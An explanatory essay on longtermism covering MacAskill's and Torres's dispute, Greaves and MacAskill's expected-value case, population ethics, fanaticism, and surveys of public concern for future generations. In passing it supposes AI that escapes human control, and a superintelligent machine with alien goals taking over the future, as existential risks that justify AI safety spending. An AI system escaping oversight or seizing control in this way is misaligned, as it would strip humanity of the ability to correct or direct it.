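# Is longtermism ordinary concern for future generations or a radical new doctrine?

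## What longtermists claim and what Torres objects to

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better should be one of the main moral priorities today. Philosophers at Oxford developed it in the 2010s, many of them within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. They focus largely on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher who named the view, presents it as a conclusion that follows from common sense. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once spent several months at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, calls it an immensely dangerous ideology.

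Both descriptions can sound right because people use "longtermism" for claims of very different strength. The mildest claim, that future people matter morally and nobody should harm them carelessly, is ordinary concern. Weak longtermism is MacAskill's own definition, that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority ("weak" only marks the contrast with the stronger view). Strong longtermism puts the far future first. Its main defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which Hilary Greaves and her Oxford colleague MacAskill argue that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. They defend an axiological version, about which options are better, and a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Someone can accept the first kind of claim without the second, for example by agreeing that giving away half her income would be better but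 denying that she has a duty to do it.

### From a broken bottle to a moral priority

In *The Case for Longtermism*, a 2022 New York Times essay, MacAskill bases weak longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives better. He supports the first premise with an example in which a hiker drops a glass bottle and leaves the pieces on the trail, where a child later cuts herself. The cut is equally bad whether it happens in a week, a decade or a century.

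Few people would disagree with that, but the bottle example supports only ordinary concern for future generations. The hiker has a duty not to leave a hazard behind, cleaning it up takes a minute, and the child will come down the trail whatever he does. Weak longtermists want people to improve the future as well as avoid harming it, and to rank that work alongside fighting malaria and poverty. When the danger is extinction, they also care whether future people will exist at all.

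Longtermists move from caring about future people to making them a priority largely because there could be so many of them. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life in order of birth. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and its population falls to a tenth of today's, 99.5% of that combined life still lies ahead. He admits that his biggest doubt was whether anyone could do much for people so remote. He answers that technologies now in development could settle the course of history for a very long time, and that people can already act on them, for example by monitoring wastewater for new viruses or studying what goes on inside AI systems. He ranks advanced AI first among the neglected challenges.

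A person can believe that future people count and still reject weak longtermism. She may think that nobody can foresee the effects of today's choices two centuries from now, or that people now dying of preventable diseases have a stronger claim to help. She may also think that governments already do enough for future generations. Longtermism is partly a complaint that society neglects the future, and MacAskill accepted in 2019 that the view would stop being true if society came to care about the future as much as it should.

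In 2022 MacAskill described the premises of longtermism as simple and not particularly controversial, but added that taking them seriously amounts to a moral revolution. He attributes the strangeness of the view to the present era rather than to its moral premises. The world economy now doubles about every 19 years, whereas doubling once took centuries. MacAskill argues that growth this fast cannot last even ten thousand years, so people alive today live at an unusual and perhaps decisive time. A reader can doubt this claim about history and technology without doubting the moral point about the child and the glass. MacAskill also denies that longtermists must sacrifice the present for the future, and he points to policies that serve both, such as giving up fossil fuels, whose smoke kills millions of people early every year. Strong longtermism makes this less reassuring, because it gives the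 far future more weight whenever the two conflict.

### Where the idea and the name came from

The stronger idea is older. In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only extinction takes away all the history still to come. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quantified a similar idea. He argued that utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being they produce, should care much more about whether humanity ever settles space, where vast populations could live, than about how soon it does. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage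 point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Nick Beckstead went further in his 2013 doctoral thesis. The 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, quotes his main claim, that what matters most, in expectation, is the trajectory of our descendants over "the coming millions, billions, and trillions of years".

None of this work had a common name until MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017. He defined it then as the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important determinant of the value of our actions, which is strong longtermism. In 2019 he redefined the unqualified term as a weaker claim, partly for tactical reasons. He guessed that most people would find the weaker claim attractive, whereas even supporters found the stronger one unintuitive, and he noted that environmentalists and feminists had succeeded without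 claiming that their cause always comes first. He settled on the present wording, "a key moral priority", only in November 2021. By then Torres had published both of the essays that made the dispute famous, so a critic writing that year was responding to a definition that was still changing.

### Torres's case

In two 2021 essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, July) and *Against Longtermism* (Aeon, October), Torres insists that longtermism is not the same as caring about the long term. The Current Affairs essay says that "you ought to care equally about people no matter when they exist". MacAskill asks for less than this. He lets people care more about their contemporaries than about their descendants, much as they care more about their own children than about strangers. Torres also wants climate change among the top global priorities, in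 part because of what it will do to people hundreds or thousands of years from now. This comes close to weak longtermism as MacAskill defines it.

Torres objects first to a picture of what the future is for. Bostrom and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), speak of humanity's "potential", and Torres takes fulfilling it to mean subjugating nature, replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species, colonizing the universe and filling it with simulated minds. Bostrom and Ord have both written warmly about futures of roughly this kind. Yet the definitions of weak and strong longtermism don't specify any such future; a person could hold that the far future matters most and hope for a billion quiet years on Earth. *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, complains that outsiders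 who find longtermism unsettling have typically confused it with something like transhumanism, the project of transforming human beings through technology. The post itself criticizes longtermism as boring and insufficiently practical.

In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield, a defender of longtermism, had earlier answered a short book by Torres (who then published as Phil Torres). Belfield granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's but also Greaves and MacAskill's, do not face the same problems.

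Torres's moral objection is that longtermism makes present suffering look trivial. The objection concerns reasoning by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is that 10¹⁴ people, a hundred trillion, are still to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore has an expected gain of 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸, or a million lives. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that lowers the chance of extinction by that amount. Because the results have equal value, they would have to flip a coin. The example illustrates the calculation fairly. But Greaves and MacAskill make that calculation on total utilitarian assumptions, which count the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist as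 a gain like any other, and the strength of their wider case depends on how much of it holds without those assumptions.

Torres finds the same attitude in how longtermists treat climate change. Ord puts the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. These estimates are empirical, and someone with only ordinary concern for future generations could accept them. Longtermists go further and rank problems largely by the risk of such a catastrophe, even though warming can ruin millions of lives without coming close to causing one.

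Torres quotes a startling passage from Beckstead's thesis. Beckstead reasons that workers in rich countries produce and invent more, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. Other things being equal, it now seems to him "substantially more important" to save someone in a rich country than someone in a poor one. Torres sees support for white supremacy in this. But Beckstead was writing about side effects, not the worth of persons, and other things are far from equal, because a donation saves many more lives in poor countries. He gave to poverty charities himself as a graduate student. Still, he says in the same passage that saving either life is about equally important by ordinary enlightened humanitarian standards, so he acknowledges that his reasoning departs from the ordinary view.

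### What the missing words change

Defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Torres of selective quotation, and in two cases the original texts support the accusation. In one, Torres quotes Bostrom's 2003 statement that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but omits the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The omission matters because Bostrom also considers a different theory, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. He concludes that a follower of that theory should treat existential risk as very important but not completely dominating if nobody now alive will live to benefit from the resources of space. But Bostrom also writes that utilitarians are not the only ones who should strongly oppose the waste of so many potential lives, and he extends his conclusion about prioritizing existential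 risk to any view that adds up the good across people and does not discount it over time.

Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that the breakdown of global civilization, if humanity recovered, would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence Bostrom says that perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Bostrom seems colder if you read only the first sentence. But the second also repeats that the two disasters differ in kind, so it keeps the ranking Torres objects to.

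Greaves and MacAskill endorse strong longtermism themselves, so they cannot be defended as only exploring what utilitarians should think, although their defenders on the forum offered that defence for them too. They assume total utilitarianism for part of the paper to simplify the argument, then argue that the conclusion holds without it. They write that they believe strong longtermism to be "of the utmost importance", and that much of what the world prioritises would change if society adopted it.

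Greaves and MacAskill softened their wording between the 2019 draft and the June 2021 revision. In the draft, they wrote that, in evaluating actions, one can at first "often simply ignore" everything that happens in the next 100 or even 1,000 years, and that "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers". They removed both remarks from the revision and changed their description of neglecting the far future from a "grave moral error" to a "serious mistake". In July 2021, Torres quoted the two removed remarks beside figures from the revision, without telling readers that Greaves and MacAskill had dropped them.

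The revision also narrowed the thesis, from the draft's "wide class of decision situations" to only the most important ones facing people today, mainly how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open, and which career to choose. According to the axiological version, every option in those situations that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney later made the question of scope explicit. They distinguish the minimal form that the standard arguments establish from an expansive one, on which far-future effects decide nearly every choice and will continue to do so even after heavy spending on longtermist causes. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

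Much of the method in the old sentence survives. Greaves and MacAskill still say that, where their condition holds, one can find the near-best options by looking "in the first instance only" at far-future effects. They now add that they do not regard the available near-term benefits as small in absolute terms, only as many times smaller than what the far future offers. This answers the charge that they think present suffering is trivial, but it offers less to someone waiting for a bednet, because a donor with a fixed budget chooses by comparing the benefits.

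### Could it excuse atrocities?

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism contains the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe, because any means seems permissible if the end is astronomically good. In footnote 38, Greaves and MacAskill consider whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences by helping to bring about a more liberal and democratic world. They answer no, for two reasons. First, prohibitions on such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and the prospect of a better outcome does not override them. Second, some other option can almost always achieve a similar long-term good without the crime. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

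Their deontic argument has the same limit. They claim that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious side-constraint, meaning a moral limit on what one may do for the sake of the good, stands in the way. Where such a constraint applies, the argument does not require anyone to break it. So the text does not license atrocity, and Torres's essay would have been fairer if it had included the footnote, although Torres does mention that some longtermists have recently proposed constraints. The reply still has a weakness, because the protection comes from moral beliefs added to the expected-value calculation. A strict consequentialist, who thinks that only outcomes matter, does not share those beliefs and has only the second reason, which holds "in almost all cases".

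Torres is less worried about philosophers than about politicians who might adopt only the arithmetic. Comparing quotations with their originals can show what Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill asserted, but not whether they are right or what powerful people will do with their ideas. Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar whom Torres cites and who is otherwise sympathetic to longtermism, imagined how it might go wrong. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president persuaded by Bostrom's calculations might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. The calculations would not really justify the attack, since it could easily raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, but the president might not consider that before ordering it.

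## How far the arguments go beyond ordinary concern

Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 case for strong longtermism rests on comparing how much good $100 can do when spent in different ways. They start with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the good that $100 can do in the next hundred years or so, and then look for spending that does far more good after that period.

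### What $100 buys

Most effects of an action fade, so Greaves and MacAskill look for persistent states, which the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligent machine, which could copy itself and never die, might be another. If money spent now changes the odds of ending up in a bad state, the benefit depends on how many people are still to come. Their main estimate of that number is 10²⁴. They think any reasonable estimate must be at least this high, because the largest scenarios dominate the average. For example, a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected number. They also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸. For their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, they exclude space settlement and conscious machines and assume ten billion people a century for a million years.

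For AI they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. That is an absolute reduction of 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵. If 10²⁴ people are to come, $1 billion is then worth 10¹⁹ lives, and each $100 is worth a trillion. Similar sums for other risks give these results:

| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
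|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate, pandemic spending is slightly less cost-effective than bednets, and asteroid detection is about 800 times less cost-effective. Anyone who refuses to count on space settlement or digital minds must therefore rely on the AI estimate, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence". The risk they assume has some support, since experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%. But the claim that $1 billion would reduce that risk by 1% in relative terms is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate.

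The estimates leave a wide margin for error. A hundred lives is 4,000 times the 0.025 saved by bednets, so if the risk is 0.1%, bednets save more lives only if $1 billion averts fewer than one in 400,000 of the catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to be so pessimistic about both the size of the risk and our ability to reduce it that bednets come out ahead, though they accept that others dispute this. A critic could also argue that the spending might increase the risk, since some safety work might speed up dangerous technology.

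### Whether unborn people lose anything

All these figures depend on the total view, which adds up the welfare in a population and so counts it as a loss when a happy life never begins. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people feel extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, but they agree less about why. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the trillions who were never born would have lost nothing. Someone who holds this view can ignore nearly all the lives counted in the asteroid and pandemic rows.

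The total view ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. It therefore implies that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and it is a well-known difficulty for the view.

The MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* for the Boston Review in August 2022. In the review, *The New Moral Mathematics*, he grants that most people who worry about climate change would accept MacAskill's simple premises, but he objects to the conclusion MacAskill draws from them, that we should try to ensure that "future civilization will be big". That step depends on contested claims about the value of creating people. Setiya prefers the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better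 nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in a slogan in 1973: making people happy is morally good, but making happy people is morally neutral.

Neutrality has an absurd implication if it means that adding a happy person is exactly as good as not adding one. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life or give the same child a better one. If each option is exactly as good as having no child, the two are exactly as good as each other. Setiya answers that neutral options are "on a par" rather than equal. Being a philosopher may be on a par with being a poet at either of two salaries, but the higher salary is still better for the philosopher. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, instead treats adding happy people as neutral only if no other available outcome would have been better still for those same people. She says this restriction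 can be relaxed in various ways.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, complains in *Puzzles for Everyone* that Setiya mentions no costs of neutrality. He points out that neutrality makes a future utopia no better than a barren rock, and that it lets a good enough party for people now alive compensate for the end of humanity. It would have allowed the same trade in Cleopatra's time, before any of us were born. It also puts the utopia only on a par with a huge population with lives barely worth living. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other principle, and ordinary concern for future generations is not enough to decide which one.

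Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid the dispute over population ethics. In some AI catastrophes, the future is as populous as it would have been, but worse: a dictator uses superintelligence to make his rule permanent, or a machine with alien goals fills the galaxy with workers. Preventing these outcomes would make future lives better without changing how many there are, and most theories of population ethics count that as a gain. The exceptions are views on which outcomes containing different people are not comparable, and Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible.

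This is a good reply, but it fits badly with their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, which assumes that no AI will ever be conscious. They say that the workers in a machine-run future might be almost entirely AIs. For a person-affecting theorist who also doubts that AIs can be conscious, the main AI risk that still counts is permanent dictatorship, but the figure of 100 lives per $100 covers AI catastrophes of every kind. She may still favour AI safety for the sake of people alive now, though that is a different argument from theirs.

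### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Fanaticism is the willingness to take such gambles however small the chance of success, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection to fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

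Greaves and MacAskill also reply, more practically, that the chances are not so small. On their estimate, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Cyclists wear helmets against a risk of about one in a million for every 35 miles, and this is not considered fanatical. The reply is weaker for a single donor. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a $10,000 gift averts a catastrophe at one in ten billion, and concede that few everyday decisions depend on chances that small. (They attach that figure to a more cautious assumption, that the 1 in 100,000 chance costs $10 billion, but it follows from the $1 billion cost. At $10 billion, the gift's chance would be one in a hundred billion.) So a government could fund AI safety for the same kind of reason that it regulates aircraft, but a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets needs much more confidence in expected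 value.

Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas give the other reply. They start with a large benefit that is certain, then swap it for one that is very slightly less likely but many times larger, and keep repeating the swap. Each swap looks like an improvement. After enough swaps, what remains is a minute chance of something astronomically good. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), that gamble is better than the original certainty.

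Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up transitivity or be "timid", which means that at some step they refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize no matter how much larger the prize becomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity leads to extreme caution in some cases, and that it can make the value of a choice depend on events in parts of the universe that the choice cannot affect. Chappell stresses that this is a problem for every theory of choice under uncertainty, not only for utilitarianism. But a proof that every option has drawbacks does not show that fanaticism has the least serious ones, and Greaves and MacAskill defend their position only tentatively.

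### Whether anyone can steer the far future

Even a choice of where to shop changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Some philosophers conclude that we are clueless about whether any action does more good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill answer that these unintended effects cancel out in expectation, because nobody has a reason to expect that choosing one shop over the other will lead to better future people. Work on AI safety has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to suppose that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

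Greaves and MacAskill's own example of a medieval longtermist is harder to dismiss. He would probably not have thought of the value of speeding up science, and he might have spent his money on spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill say that a person can allow for possibilities she hasn't thought of and still act rationally on the evidence she has. They may be right about rationality, but the medieval longtermist could have defended his spending in the same way.

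Christian Tarsney models the worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is work to reduce existential risk, for which he makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that if all humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The AI figures that Greaves and MacAskill use imply 10⁻⁸ for the same money, half a million times as much.

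The benefit lasts only until some later event cancels it. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the money saved, or a new intelligent species might evolve and fill the gap that extinction would have left. If such events arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the longtermist option is then

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

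where V(t) is the value that civilization produces in year t, and Tarsney starts the clock a thousand years from now.

The result depends on r and on whether humanity leaves Earth. If humanity settles the stars, V(t) grows roughly with the cube of time, because settlers spread outwards in a sphere. The longtermist option is then better if r is below about 0.000135 a year, which means an average wait of more than 7,400 years for a cancelling event. If humanity stays on Earth, V(t) is constant and r must be below 0.000000012, an average wait of more than 80 million years. According to Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney thinks the star-settling case probably passes his test and the Earthbound case probably fails. Under less pessimistic assumptions, where the money cuts risk by one in ten billion and a future Earth supports a hundred times today's value, r need only be below about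 0.006.

Uncertainty about the future also favours longtermism in the calculation, but it can make the result depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose the star-settling model has a probability of one in a thousand, very low values of r have the same probability, and a future of vast computers running happy minds has a probability of one in a million. The longtermist option is then worth over a hundred billion times as much as the health programmes. If those probabilities are independent, this result rests on a combined chance of one in a trillion, so a person who rejects fanaticism has no reason to be persuaded by it.

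David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of longtermism, showed how much the value of reducing extinction risk now depends on the risks of later centuries. Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r, so that civilization's expected value is v(1 − r)/r. If we cut only this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v, whatever the value of r. A higher r means that there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of civilization, and eliminating it is worth one century, whether the risk is 20% or 1% a century.

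Longtermists therefore need the danger to fall sharply and stay low if they are to reach astronomical values. The conjecture that it will is known as the time of perils. Tarsney calls it plausible but highly speculative. He notes that a century ago almost nobody could have imagined the risks that worry people most today, and that settling other planets would give little protection against superintelligence or engineered pathogens. A longtermist can reply that she doesn't need to be sure the risk will fall. If she gives only a 10% chance to it falling to one in 10,000 per century, then halving a 20% risk now is worth about a hundred centuries instead of half a century. Acting on a 10% chance is not fanatical, so the dispute is then about whether the evidence supports 10% or something far smaller.

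The case for reducing extinction risk also remains stronger under Thorstad's result than it first seems. With ten billion people a century, spending $1 billion to cut this century's total extinction risk by 1% would gain 100 million lives on the total view, or ten per $100. That is far more per dollar than bednets save, if $1 billion can cut the risk that much.

Thorstad later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. The volume contains *The Case for Strong Longtermism* alongside work by critics. One chapter, by Alexandrie and Eden, challenges the special importance given to extinction, which goes back to Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. Their introduction to it in the contributors' *Summary thread* compares extinction with a disaster that kills 10% of humanity. If the population never makes up the loss, the smaller disaster also removes 10% of all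 future people, and preventing it does as much good per present life saved as preventing extinction. Preventing extinction does more good per life saved only if humanity would at least partly recover from lesser disasters. Longtermists usually assume that it would, but the population models they examine do not guarantee it.

### From better to ought

Even if longtermist spending does the most good, it does not follow that anyone must spend that way. Greaves and MacAskill argue, in what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, that people have a duty to do the most good when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is minor and no serious side-constraint forbids it. They think that the choice of a charity or a career now meets those conditions. Most non-consequentialists already accept something similar, for instance that in wartime people lose much of their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries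 and stay at home with their families.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen responded to the 2019 version of the argument with a well-known case. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many philosophers hold that we should rescue him no matter how many millions are watching. Yet if small pleasures add up, leaving him there produces the better outcome when the audience is large enough. So however much value is at stake, that alone doesn't settle what we ought to do.

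The case bears on longtermism because longtermist projects typically give each of an enormous number of possible people a tiny chance of a large benefit, whereas a bednet gives a few children a substantial chance of one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, also makes only a tiny difference to any other individual but may still have a duty to act. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and a donor who moves money away from malaria prevention may be doing something close to that.

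Mogensen also draws on the non-identity problem. Large-scale policies change who is born, so a better future would mostly contain different people from a worse one, and nobody in particular would be better off. He thinks it plausible that such improvements make the world better without creating an obligation to bring them about. Greaves and MacAskill have a stronger answer here, which is that climate policy also changes who is born, and governments clearly ought to act on climate change.

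### What ordinary concern already includes

The climate example shows that ordinary concern extends beyond cases like the broken bottle on the trail. People who want emissions cut for the sake of the next century accept duties towards people whose existence depends on the policy. They also accept that a society should pay to reduce a small chance of disaster, and that it should not leave its descendants under a permanent tyranny. If superintelligent AI carries anything like the risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume, these beliefs are enough to justify serious public work to reduce it.

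Putting the far future first takes more than ordinary concern for future generations. A person also has to weigh welfare almost equally whenever it occurs and let very large numbers of very small chances outweigh help for people now in danger. If her reason is to prevent extinction, she must usually count the absence of happy people as a loss. She must also believe that today's spending can change the odds and that the change will last, and she could accept every moral premise while doubting both. Supporters of weak longtermism do not have to show that helping the far future does more good than buying bednets, so they can refuse the donor's one-in-ten-billion gamble and accept Thorstad's more modest values.

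## What the public, economists and governments accept

MacAskill's case that longtermism follows from common sense depends partly on what people believe, which psychologists have begun to study. Most people they have surveyed say that future generations matter, even those centuries away. Far fewer put preventing extinction ahead of present problems when they have to choose.

### How far concern reaches

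Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked about 500 Americans which of the next 50 generations they would include in their circle of moral concern, counting each generation as 25 years. On average, concern ended after 28 generations, or about 700 years. A second group of about 500 guessed what the average American would say, and their average guess was 21 generations, about 175 years too short. People chose a shorter horizon for public decisions, on average wanting society to keep 17 generations in mind and elected officials 16. They guessed that others would say about 13 in both cases.

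Probably few people gave an answer close to the average of 28 generations. Answers could range only from 0 to 50, and their standard deviation was 21, not far below the maximum possible for that average, so many people must have answered near 0 or near 50. Any concern also counted, however slight, so someone who cared a little about the 28th generation was treated the same as someone who cared about it as much as about her own grandchildren.

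Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, used a stricter test. A sample of 1,000 adults, weighted to match the US population, rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 100, separately for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. One statement was almost exactly MacAskill's definition of weak longtermism. About 23% of respondents had an average rating above 75 for the nearest period and stayed at 75 or above for the later ones. Respondents did not have to rank the future against other priorities, so a person could agree strongly with all seven statements and feel just as strongly about healthcare.

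Answers to such questions depend heavily on whether people can compare the distant future with a nearer period. The psychologists who designed the scale first tried it on 903 Americans, who rated their concern for one period at a time on a seven-point scale. People who began with the next 100 years gave that period 6.10 on average, and people who began with 10,000 years gave it 6.05. These averages are close partly because hardly anyone denies that it is important to consider the long-term consequences of our actions, so most answers fall near the top of the scale. But people who began with 100 years then gave 10,000 years an average of only 5.52. When later versions showed all the periods side by side, most people's concern fell clearly as the periods got further away.

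Law, Gittle and colleagues also asked about 20 measures to protect future generations, and between 70% and 87% of Americans supported each one. A majority of Republicans backed each measure except a law to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy. Another 1,000 people, asked to guess the level of support, underestimated it by 28 to 46 percentage points. However, the researchers chose these 20 measures because they were the most popular of 50 in an earlier test. Several, such as more accessible polling places and a retirement age of 75 for federal judges, would also appeal to people who never think beyond their own children.

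In another experiment, some participants worked through MacAskill's story of the broken bottle, read three principles of longtermism and wrote about what they could do for future people. In a national sample of 1,004, the exercise raised stated concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for ten policies. An earlier online sample had shown a small effect on both. People can evidently accept longtermism's simple premises without changing their minds about what governments should do. Learning how many other Americans supported such measures increased people's own support.

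Giving these answers required no sacrifice. The scale's designers came closer to measuring behaviour when they offered 1,197 people the chance to do up to 12 pages of tedious number-spotting, with each page earning a small donation for a longtermist fund. People with high concern for every period completed 3.3 pages on average, and everyone else 2.1. Stated concern explained only about 4% of the variation in effort, so it is a poor guide to what people would give up for the far future, whether through higher taxes or less help for people alive now.

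### Where extinction ranks

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from two ways of asking about priorities. In 2022, 62.7% of 185 Americans surveyed agreed that governments and society should put reducing extinction risk above everything else. In 2024, 251 others ranked eight issues. On average, they put healthcare first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction came sixth, ahead of only transport and car crashes. People disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue, and some ranked it near the top.

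Few of the 185 Americans dismissed the danger as remote. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but the median chance at which they would make preventing it the top priority was 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143, the two figures were 15% and 40%. Among the Americans, 71.4% set the threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that preventing extinction should not yet be the top priority. But 62.7% of the 185 had said that it should be, so at least a third must have contradicted themselves. This makes the 62.7% weak evidence that the public would put preventing extinction first.

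A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 400 million lives, not counting future generations. Coleman and colleagues tested whether learning to reason this way would change people's priorities. Part of a sample of 568 took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying an event's probability by the harm it would do, and 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems. Their priorities were the same as those of people who had no lesson. The threshold stayed at about 20%, and the median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

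In another experiment, with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk to a city of a million. This lowered their threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but again their priorities did not change.

These results suggest that people do not set their priorities by calculating expected value. But they do not prove that people reject expected value as a guide, because the expected value of spending on a risk depends on how much of the risk the money can remove. Most participants thought society could reduce the risk, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask by how much. They also did not closely examine whether people feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now, which would be a moral reason for the same ranking.

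A different question is what makes extinction bad. Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that leaves survivors and one that doesn't, and guessed that most people would see the larger difference between peace and the war with survivors. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, replacing the wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of humanity. They asked people who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, with extinction as the worst, which gap was greater. They counted those who chose the gap between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

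| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

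Parfit guessed correctly that most people would not find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. Reminding respondents of that future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this explanation, but half of the British respondents and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed. A clear majority agreed only when told that the future would be utopian, which longtermists cannot promise. Of 28 people who already worked on or cared most about existential risk, recruited largely through effective altruist channels, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without further information.

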